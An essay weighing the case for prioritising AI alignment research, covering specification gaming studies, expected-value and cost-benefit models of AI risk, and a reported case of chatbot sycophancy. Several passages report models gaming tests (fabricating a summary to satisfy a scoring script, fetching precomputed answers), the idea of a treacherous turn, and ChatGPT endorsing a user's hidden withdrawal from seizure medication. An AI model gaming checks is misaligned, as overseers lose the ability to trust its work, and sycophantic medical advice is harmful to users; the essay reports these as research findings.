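# Why Prioritise AI Alignment Research? Near-Term Harm, Small Probabilities of Vast Outcomes, and Unsolved Moral Philosophy

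## What alignment research is, and three reasons for putting it first

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers, users or society intend, and to detect when they do not. It is part of AI safety, a wider field whose members disagree about its scope. Alignment researchers work at AI companies, universities and small non-profit institutes. For more than a decade, many of them have argued, for different reasons, that alignment research deserves more money and more people than it gets.

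AI alignment is difficult partly because nobody can write down everything they want from a machine. Developers therefore train and direct AI systems using a stand-in, such as a score, a set of tests, or a human judge's rating. A system can do well on the stand-in and still fail to do what its developers wanted.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave language models a batch of small tasks, each in its own file, but left one file empty where there should have been an article to summarise. They told the models in the prompt that a script would loosely check that every task had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model Anthropic released in early 2025, found the empty file, read the scoring script and invented a summary. The script gave it a high score, even though anyone who wanted the article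 summarised would have got a fabrication.

The paper calls this specification gaming, meaning an action that scores highly but that developers or users did not intend. Every leading model in the study did it at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. The settings included a sales assistant that could meet its quota only by logging an invalid sale, and a customer-service assistant that could raise its rating by withholding the feedback link from angry customers. The researchers chose situations in which cheating took little skill, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Their comparison of four pairs of openly available models is more informative. In each pair, one model was produced by giving the other further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check. The model with the extra training gamed its tasks 32 to 170 percent more often than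 the original.

Some models cheat even when they can recognise that the user would not want it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the testing organisation METR describes asking OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program. Instead, o3 wrote code that fetched the answer the scoring software had already computed. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. By contrast, an older and much-cited system, trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, had no notion of what its designers meant by a race. METR judged the cheating it had seen relatively benign because it was easy to spot, but was more worried that clumsy attempts to train it away would leave a version that was harder to detect.

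### What it means to put it first

A person can accept all of this and still think the money should go elsewhere. To prioritise alignment research is to choose it over other uses of the same funds or the same working life, such as malaria nets or pandemic preparedness. The effective altruism movement, a network of people who try to do the most good with limited resources, judges such choices by three features of a problem: its scale (how much better the world would be without it), its neglectedness (how little others already spend on it) and its tractability (how much of it further effort would solve). One common version multiplies them:

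good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The middle term is tractability and the last is neglectedness, since a dollar is a larger share of a small budget than of a big one. *List of arguments against working on AI safety*, a page on a personal wiki, records objections to one term or another. Two of them concern neglectedness and tractability, not scale. The first is that enough people already work on the problem, so it isn't neglected. The second is that researchers can achieve little until they have advanced systems to test their techniques on, so the problem isn't yet tractable. This second objection has weakened now that researchers can study models like o3.

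Value and probability come together in an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Take some invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive, and that a research grant of a million dollars would lower the chance to 9.9999 percent. The 10 percent is the baseline risk: the probability that the catastrophe happens if nobody makes the grant. The difference made is the change in that probability that the grant causes, here one in a million. In expectation the grant saves

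0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 lives.

If the same million dollars, spent on vaccines, would save 200 people for certain, the research grant comes out ahead by forty to one.

If the baseline risk were instead 50 percent and the grant lowered it by only one in a billion, the danger would be five times greater, but the grant would save only 8 lives in expectation, far fewer than the vaccines would. Showing that catastrophe is likely is therefore not enough to justify funding a project. Baseline risk does limit how much risk a project can remove, and if a project removes a fixed fraction of the risk, doubling the risk doubles the benefit. But somebody has to estimate that fraction, and it can be negative if the project speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems.

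AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) rejects this style of reasoning and calls the use of mathematics in moral and political argument "a mere pretense of theoretical rigor". This criticism applies most to estimates of the difference made, because nobody has good data for them. It applies less to the comparison itself, because a funder who picks one grant over another has judged that it will do more good, with or without figures.

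### Three rationales

The near-term-harm rationale is that alignment research should take priority because it would prevent harm to people alive today. AI systems that do not do what people intend already harm some of these people and may do far worse within decades. This argument requires no assumptions about distant generations.

The small-probability rationale is that if humanity survives, the people still to be born could vastly outnumber those alive today, so even a tiny chance of securing their future has enormous expected value. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay that opposes this reasoning, describes a crude version in which a one-in-a-sextillion chance of helping septillions of beings (a thousand of them, in expectation) outranks anything else a person could do. Critics call such cases Pascal's mugging.

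The moral-philosophy reason for putting alignment research first is that powerful AI could permanently set humanity's course before anyone has answered hard moral questions, such as whose interests count and what makes a life go well. An obedient system would carry out a mistaken answer as faithfully as a correct one, a worry that the writer Wei Dai has done much to develop.

People who hold any of these views may speak of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The term would include a world in which everyone survives but AI systems permanently hold all the power, and it might include a comfortable world that had made a serious moral error permanent.

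### Near-term harm, and whose lives count

"Near-term harm" covers both damage that AI does now, such as a hiring program marking down women's applications, and a catastrophe that could kill the same applicants in twenty years. The catastrophe would come from far more capable systems, and nobody can be sure it will happen.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers on AI used "near-term" and "long-term" to describe four different things: how advanced the systems are, how soon their effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The hiring program is near-term in all four senses. The catastrophe is near-term only in the sense that people now living would suffer it, and most writers at the time would have called it "long-term". Such labels have led people to misread each other's arguments. For example, the computer scientist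 Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was imminent.

People also disagree about what makes one outcome better than another. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, an outcome is better if it contains more of what is valuable, whoever the people in it are. Suppose AI killed everyone next year. The deaths of 8 billion people would be bad on both views. The absence of the generations who would have followed would be bad only on the impersonal view, because on the person-affecting view never being born is not a loss for anyone.

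Someone with a person-affecting view can therefore fully accept the near-term-harm rationale, but has little reason to accept the small-probability rationale as its defenders usually state it. Researchers who study present AI systems do not necessarily hold this view, however. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention a wish to help people alive today as one motive, but others study present systems because they think advanced AI is too distant or too hard to predict, or because they think today's problems matter as much as any later ones.

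### How the reasons multiplied

The case for alignment research used to be narrower. Its best-known early form appeared in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) describes that argument as focusing on alignment, assuming that superintelligence would arrive through a sudden jump in ability, and concluding that existential catastrophe was likely. Much of the argument depended on the jump. If progress were gradual, no single system would be far enough ahead of its rivals to overpower them all, and developers could learn from their failures. A "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough not to, would also be harder to carry out, because weaker systems would presumably try it first and get caught.

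Later writers no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that even under gradual progress, human values would fade from prominence unless somebody solved alignment before advanced AI spread through the economy. Others set alignment aside and pointed to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes values. Adamczewski thought that the newer arguments had generally received less detailed treatment than the old one, and that the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential.

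One reply to the gradual story is that people would fix misaligned systems while they were still weak. A commenter on Adamczewski's summary doubted this, because the fault might be obvious but hard to repair, and the system might still be useful enough to keep. METR's findings lend this doubt some support. METR found cheating in models from more than one company, even though developers have a commercial reason to stop it.

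Richard Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, wrote after a conference at which the variety of the attendees' reasons had struck him. He counted six arguments, any one of which a person could believe without the others:

- A superintelligent system will behave as though it were maximising some goal. Nobody can write down a goal that captures human values, and the single-minded pursuit of any other would leave little of what people care about.
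- Even with a perfect description of the goal, nobody knows how to build a system that adopts it.
- AI much like today's could come to dominate the economy, while competition punishes anyone who slows down to align theirs.
- No human being is safe with absolute power over very long periods, so an AI that faithfully carries out one person's values is not enough.
- People could use obedient AI to make weapons, to entrench a tyranny or to run projects too large to supervise.
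- AI will change the world so much that trying to steer it is worthwhile, whatever the details.

Most of these arguments describe how things could go wrong, and the three rationales give reasons for putting that risk first. The arguments can therefore be combined with different rationales. Someone who fears the economic story, for example, may be worried about their children or about the next million years. The argument about unsafe humans, which Ngo credits to Dai, is closer to a rationale in its own right and leads directly to the moral questions. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had pointed out a gap in the argument from sheer impact. The argument works only if people can feasibly make a difference to the outcome, and there may have been no way to do so during the industrial revolution.

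Ngo found the proliferation of arguments mildly worrying, because when a field keeps its conclusion but changes its reasons, its members may be reasoning towards what they already want to believe. As a counterexample, he imagined an anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s whose members might have feared deliberate attack, accident, a runaway chain reaction or political upheaval, and whose overall concern would have been sound. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because he chose a fear that events bore out. A commenter on Ngo's post offered three explanations for the shift: newcomers had replaced the old arguments with their own, the original proponents had changed their minds, or readers had misunderstood them from the start. The commenter took either of the first two as weak evidence against the importance of the work.

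Arguments of this kind have redirected millions of dollars and many careers, according to the introduction to the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Garfinkel supported the field's growth, but he wanted the arguments "much more well analysed" before he would urge people to leave other good work for the field.

### What counts as AI safety

People's reasons for prioritising alignment research also affect how they define the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares three definitions. The Safety Conception includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI. The Catastrophic Conception includes only, or mainly, work on catastrophes from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks.

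Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition with three arguments. First, most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and it makes sense without any reference to extinction. Second, present and catastrophic harms can share a cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it was trained on. Third, a field that ranks projects purely by the harm they prevent should prevent more harm than one that favours a category in advance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the concern that work on catastrophes would suffer by saying that it would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it would not.

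Whether they are right depends on what counts as harm. If extinction harms only the people it kills, it is one very large harm among many. If the absence of all later generations also counts as a harm, it may outweigh every other harm, and a funder who adopts the Safety Conception will spend much as one who adopts the Catastrophic Conception would. The Engineering Conception poses the greatest threat to the moral-philosophy rationale because it excludes all conceptual and ethical work on alignment.

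"Alignment" divides people in a similar way. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe safety researchers who treat it as a problem of control and ethics researchers who treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose values a system serves. In 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one group. The split is less clean than that figure suggests, because they sorted papers largely by keyword and classed 51 percent of authors with two or more papers as mixed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would like AI companies to merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams, but their definition does not settle how a merged team should divide its budget.

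## Catastrophe within decades: the case from people now living

Effective altruists have often introduced AI risk through longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued that this was unnecessary. He cited a report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. If she was anywhere near right, people under about 50 had reason to fear that unaligned AI would kill them and everyone they knew, whatever they thought about the far future.

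Alexander also thought that longtermists and people who plan only for the next century would rarely act differently. To make them disagree, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only living people is indifferent, while a longtermist would rather remove the risk of war because of everyone who would otherwise never be born. But nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty, and Alexander then tried more realistic numbers. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which the best global health charities could save for $30 million. He doubted that anyone working on existential risk was asking for $30 million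 for such a small reduction in risk, and he thought the money could probably achieve much more. He gave no evidence for this, although his case depends on it.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, a book arguing for longtermism, replied in the comments. He agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he called the agreement between the two camps fragile. People who join because they fear for their own lives may leave if AI progress slows. They may also want AI sooner if they decide that the risk of misalignment is small compared with the immensely long and happy life aligned AI could give them. He is right that anyone who counts only the living must also count what AI could do for them, as Bostrom does in a 2026 paper on when to deploy it. But this is a stronger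 reason against slowing AI down than against alignment research, since people who hope AI will extend their lives have good reason to want it aligned.

Alexander relied on a particular forecast. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026), in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, tries to manage with much less. His premises are roughly these:

1. Humanity will build artificial superintelligence sooner or later, because nothing in principle prevents it, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance that this happens within five years.
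2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, humanity could gradually lose its power to AI systems.
4. Society should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. A 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that we cannot be confident of surviving is such a risk.

He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions, and leaves open what form they should take.

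A commenter objected that any single decade has far less than a 1 percent chance of producing superintelligence, and that today's language models are not on the way to it. Chappell answered that a decade of startling progress, in which some experts in the field are worried, is more likely to produce it than an ordinary decade. He asked whether anyone would leave the present off a list of the hundred greatest breakthrough periods in computing before superintelligence. Another commenter started from a 25 percent chance over the next century, which averages 2.5 percent a decade, and pointed out that dividing that by five still leaves 0.5 percent. It is hard to see how anyone could be confident enough to go much lower. The first commenter also made the familiar objections that AI safety is neither neglected nor tractable. Chappell's premises do not address either objection, and he said he knew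 too little about the research to comment on tractability.

His argument also doesn't get from the chance of building superintelligence to the chance of dying from it. Suppose the first is 1 percent this decade, and that superintelligence, once built, has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Each person then has a 0.1 percent risk of dying from it, a little less than an American's risk of dying on the road over the same ten years. A risk of that size deserves attention, but we can't tell how much money it deserves without putting a price on reducing it.

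### What a government should pay

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), take the price from the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people and consider three possible causes: AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Their estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risks over the next hundred years at 10, 3 and 5 percent. They then reason as follows:

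1. If the three risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 percent. The risk of at least one catastrophe is therefore 17 percent a century.
2. If the risk is the same in every decade, it must be the number x for which (1 − x)¹⁰ = 0.83. That gives 1.85 percent a decade.
3. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so each American's risk of dying in one is at least 5/9 × 1.85 percent, or 1.03 percent.
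4. About 6 percent of Americans will die of something else during the decade, which brings the figure to about 1 percent.

Shulman and Thornley describe this as about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident. Based on the 41,000 road deaths a year they cite, it is closer to eight times.

AI accounts for a little over half of the 1 percent. That share is the least secure part of the estimate. Other published estimates of AI risk vary widely, and Shulman and Thornley treat all of Ord's 10 percent as mass death, although it is the risk of an existential catastrophe, which most people might survive. On the other hand, 5/9 is too low for an AI that kills everyone. Shulman and Thornley also concede that the worst danger from AI may lie more than a decade away. But they expect human-level AI sooner than Ord, who gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2120, and an earlier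 arrival would put more of the risk within the lifetimes of people now living.

Economists use the value of a statistical life to express a risk of death in dollars. Suppose each of 10,000 workers will accept an extra one-in-10,000 risk of dying this year for $1,000 more in wages. Together they receive $10 million and can expect one additional death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks to themselves, not the price of a particular person's life. American agencies estimate it mainly from the higher wages that dangerous jobs pay. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021 and uses $14.2 million for 2025.

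Shulman and Thornley then price a ten-year programme for the US government:

| Measures, over ten years | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity work in the Biden administration's 2023 budget (vaccines, protective equipment and so on) | 176.4 |
| A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would watch wastewater and waterways for new pathogens | 122.4 |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | 0.8 |
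| Nuclear measures, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert | up to 10 |
| AI safety and governance, including alignment research | up to 10 |
| Total | 319.6 |

They round the total up to $400 billion and claim that the programme would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. This means that it would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation (0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million, with some rounding down). Even at $7 million a life, the bottom of the department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit at 7 percent a year. This leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About $517 billion of that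 benefit goes to Americans already alive.

These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better guess for the reduction in risk. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. Counting foreign lives would increase the benefits further, as would counting the smaller disasters that the same measures prevent.

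Only about 3 percent of the money goes to AI, so the result supports alignment research less than it first appears to. Shulman and Thornley do not estimate what the AI spending would achieve on its own, and the package could pass their test even if it achieved nothing. They can defend the pandemic spending separately. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so a measure that lowers the annual risk by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Nobody can make that calculation for AI, because there is no record of comparable AI disasters.

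The AI item would need to reduce risk only slightly to justify its cost. If a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.0016 percentage points. That is less than one six-hundredth of the AI risk that Ord's figure implies for the decade. For someone who accepts only a tenth of Ord's figure, it is still less than one sixtieth of the risk. A decade of well-funded research could plausibly achieve this, but Shulman and Thornley have no measurement showing that it would.

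### The overshoot objection

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they advise longtermists not to base government policy on it. Many voters reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The premise also justifies far more than better funding for pandemic defence and AI safety. If the loss would be that great, almost any sacrifice by the present generation is worth a tiny reduction in the risk. A government that believed this might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to restart civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut Social Security and medical care to fund these projects. No democratic government could keep this up, and Shulman and Thornley think it would be wrong to try.

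A longtermist can resist some of this, because counting future people equally does not commit anyone to imposing unlimited sacrifices on present people, just as counting foreigners equally does not commit a government to giving away its whole budget. But a finance ministry cannot calculate from these limits on sacrifice how much risk reduction a billion dollars has to buy, as it can from the value of a statistical life.

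Shulman and Thornley also argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. They expect the best measures to pass a cost-benefit test, and later measures to add less because earlier ones have already removed part of the risk. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the first probability would reduce the combined risk by half a percentage point, and so would an observatory that halves the second. But once the observatory exists, the safer laboratories would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a point. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it does not establish that the cost-benefit policy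 would achieve almost as much. For that claim, Shulman and Thornley offer a sketch, explicitly not to scale, of where various measures might fall.

Shulman and Thornley make an exception for what they call pure longtermist goods, which do little for people now living but improve humanity's long-term prospects. The main example is a refuge, a well-stocked shelter from which a small group could rebuild after a disaster. A refuge would save too few lives to pass the usual test. But some people would pay for one on moral grounds, just as they pay to protect wilderness they will never visit, and Shulman and Thornley think governments should count that willingness to pay. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. In their view, longtermists may persuade their fellow citizens to give more, but should not lobby the government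 to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

This compromise assumes that governments will keep using cost-benefit analysis to value lives. Shulman and Thornley reasonably called it a standard tool, as American presidents have required it for major regulations since the 1980s. But in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the lives saved by its rules on fine particles and ozone, saying its earlier estimates were too uncertain. Officials who reject those estimates as too uncertain are unlikely to accept a dollar value for deaths from superintelligence.

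### Jones's condition

Shulman and Thornley ask whether one package is worth its cost, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how large the budget should be. He notes first that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3 percent of those it infected. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per head, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death.

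That would be the right price for removing the whole risk. To find out how much to spend when money removes only part of it, Jones imagines one person who stands for the whole country. She has an income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period AI kills her with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If she survives, the rest of her life is worth V, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. She chooses x to maximise

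u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where u(c) is the satisfaction she gets from consuming c. One more dollar of safety costs her the satisfaction of the last dollar she would have consumed, u′(c). In return it lowers her risk by −δ′(x), and each unit of risk she avoids is worth βV. At the best level of spending, the cost and the gain are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

Dividing both sides by u′(c), multiplying both by x/c, and then multiplying and dividing the right-hand side by δ(x) gives

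x/c = [−δ′(x) × x/δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV/(u′(c) × c)].

The left-hand side is safety spending divided by consumption, or s/(1 − s) if s is the share of income that goes to safety. The first bracket is the elasticity of risk to spending: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Next comes the risk itself. The last bracket is the value of the rest of her life, measured in years of consumption. So

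spending share ÷ consumption share = elasticity × risk × value of life.

Jones thinks it plausible that spending 1 percent more would cut the risk by at least 0.01 percent of itself, for example from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. That is an elasticity of 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1 percent. A $10 million life is worth about 180 times average American consumption, which was $56,000 in 2023. Multiplying the three gives

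0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

On this basis he suggests that it could be right to spend at least 1.8 percent of GDP, without counting any future generation.

The elasticity changes with the size of the budget, so Jones also builds a fuller model that specifies how spending lowers risk. In his baseline, the danger comes after ten years, and the risk is 1 percent with no spending. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 percent. The best budget in this model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The best budget falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if Jones gives modest weight to one future generation.

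Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he chose, such as a risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs. In those runs, the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The best budget is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1 percent, the figure used to illustrate Chappell's argument above, and the other inputs stay at his baseline values.

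Jones has a shortcut for finding when it is best to spend nothing, which is when the product of three numbers is below 1. The numbers are what people would pay to escape the removable part of the risk (0.6 of a year's GDP in the baseline), the share of that removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), and the number of years in the period (10). The baseline product is 3, so Jones concludes that spending is well worth it.

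Multiplying by the number of years appears to be a mistake. Spending a year's GDP removes half of a harm worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, so it returns 0.3 for every 1 spent, however long the period lasts. Jones seems to have measured spending in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years, which overstates the value of life relative to money tenfold. His opening figures have the same problem. Removing the entire 1 percent risk is worth little more than a year's GDP, yet the baseline plan costs about 1.6 years' GDP and removes only a third of the risk. With consistent units, the best baseline budget is zero until the initial risk exceeds about 2.5 percent, which is still below the 5 percent median in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. The headline figures of 15.8 and 8.1 percent therefore deserve little weight.

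The simpler calculation still holds after the same correction, but it gives a smaller figure. The 1.8 percent becomes a share of one year's consumption, spread over the decade. That is about $1,000 in total for each American, or some $34 billion a year for the country. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year. Even if spending is now ten times higher, Jones's main point would stand. He told Dave Gilson of Stanford's business school (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

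### The number nobody has measured

The corrected sum still depends on an elasticity of 0.01, which Jones calls plausible but does not estimate. The elasticity also has to hold at the recommended budget, not just at today's, which is perhaps $100 million. If it holds today, an extra million dollars lowers a 1 percent risk by one in a million. That would save 340 American lives in expectation, at about $3,000 each, making AI safety one of the best purchases any government could make. But the first $100 million may have paid for the most promising work, and the same researchers might not be able to use $34 billion well.

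Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic about how much spending reduces risk than Jones is in his fuller model. They guess that $400 billion would lower total risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. On Jones's curve, the same reduction in AI risk alone would cost about $10 trillion, roughly 25 times as much. The spending easily passes a cost-benefit test under their guess but fails under his when both use the same units. Neither guess comes from data. The guesses may differ partly because Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of particular measures while Jones models spending in general, but no one has shown which is closer to the truth for alignment research.

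A newer model has the same weakness. Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies an AI company that must divide its computing power between serving customers, safety research and making its models more capable. In one scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the probability starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These effects are far larger than any in Jones's paper, but they depend on how quickly Gan assumes safety research makes AI less dangerous. He describes the results as a scenario built from judgments about risk. Jones likewise treated the effectiveness of spending as an open question in slides he presented in August 2025. He ended by asking which strategies would work, though he called spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, straightforward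 to justify.

### What asteroid defence shows

The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion but doubts that governments will spend nearly as much as he recommends. She compares AI risk with asteroid risk, which governments already spend money to reduce. An asteroid could cause human extinction, and a smaller one could destroy a city. In 2022 NASA showed that it could push an asteroid off course. Chevalier generously estimates that the whole American effort has cost $3 billion, and guesses that it has permanently halved the annual risk to the United States, from 2.4 in a million to 1.2 in a million. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 of the country's 340 million people in expectation. This works out to around $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

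Some of that gap arises because she counts a strike anywhere in the United States by an asteroid just big enough to destroy a city as if it would kill every American. The chance of such a strike makes up nearly half of her 2.4 in a million. Without those strikes, the price rises to about $1.2 million a life, which is still only a sixth of Jones's figure.

A bigger problem is that a buyer who pays $0.75 million for something may value it at more than that. A person who pays $2 for a loaf of bread might have paid $20. Chevalier's figure measures how much the government values a life only if another dollar would have saved as many lives as the earlier ones did, which she openly assumes. If the first billion bought the easy gains and the next would have bought much less, the government could value a life at $7.5 million and still have been right to stop where it did.

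She offers two explanations for the low spending. The public may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or people may want protection but be unable to judge whether their government is buying enough. Her own evidence favours the second. In a 2023 Pew survey, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, and 60 percent thought it should be the agency's highest priority. The survey did not ask what they would pay, so it cannot confirm Jones's $7.5 million either. But the wages people demand for dangerous work are better evidence of how much they value their own lives than a space agency's budget is. Her asteroid figures show what governments do, so they are strongest as evidence against Shulman and Thornley's hope that governments will adopt the right policy once somebody makes the case for it.

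However much governments value lives, they also have a reason to underspend and let other countries pay. When one country deflects an asteroid, every other country benefits, and Chevalier expects the same free-riding with AI. The United States is large enough for the spending to make sense anyway, since Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion benefit counts only American lives. For a country of 5 million people, the same reduction in risk would be worth about $10 billion, far less than the $400 billion cost, so it would do better to wait for another country to pay.

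Chevalier is more worried that other countries would respond to American limits on AI development by taking greater risks themselves. This is less of a problem for alignment research than for a slowdown. Other countries could undo the benefits of an American slowdown by using it to build faster, but if they copy published safety methods without paying for them, their systems still become safer.

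## Harm from AI systems in use today

The effect of research is easier to measure for harm that AI already does than for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Researchers can find the people affected, count how often a system fails, change the system and count again. Nobody can say how much a given amount of research would lower the risk of a catastrophe. Some people conclude that alignment research should address existing harm first.

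Technical alignment research began partly with the study of accidents that ordinary machine-learning systems might cause. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described such accidents, and Roytburg and Miller credit the paper with turning the worries of philosophers such as Bostrom into a research agenda. Its main example was a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid vases (a negative side effect), or cover up a mess because it was rewarded whenever it saw no mess (reward hacking, much the same as specification gaming). Its owner could not check every room (the problem of scalable oversight). It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket as an experiment (unsafe exploration), or apply behaviour it had learned in an office to a factory where that behaviour was dangerous (distributional shift).

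The robot was imaginary. By 2026 there were real cases to study, some of them in products that millions of people use.

### A chatbot that went along

In January 2026 Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, asked ChatGPT whether she could cut her dose of an anti-seizure drug. She had lost her job at Amazon, needed another by mid-February to stay in the United States, and felt that the drug slowed her speech and thinking. The Insider's *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства*, a Russian news report based on The New York Times's reading of the chats, says that ChatGPT drew up schedules for reducing her dose to zero within weeks and approved of her hiding the plan from her doctor. She told it at least 158 times that coming off the drug worried her. It attributed her lapses of consciousness to her brain adjusting, and when she asked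 in her last days whether to start the drug again, it told her to hold out. She died in February, and the official cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

Her parents sued OpenAI in October. According to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026), OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. No court has yet decided whether the chatbot caused her death. Eight American states have filed their own suits alleging that ChatGPT harmed users, including teenagers.

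Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training is a plausible cause, because developers reward chatbots partly for replies that people like, and people often like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model Wan later used, because the updated model flattered users. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

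We can't tell from lawsuits how often this happens, but some evidence suggests that developers can reduce it. The Insider reports that in April 2026 researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini tended to support users' delusions, including when users asked about giving up psychiatric drugs. Claude and GPT-5.2 broke off such conversations and advised users to seek help. OpenAI made both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so a company can evidently improve on its earlier chatbot in this respect, although the comparison doesn't show which change in training caused the improvement.

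### The break-in at Hugging Face

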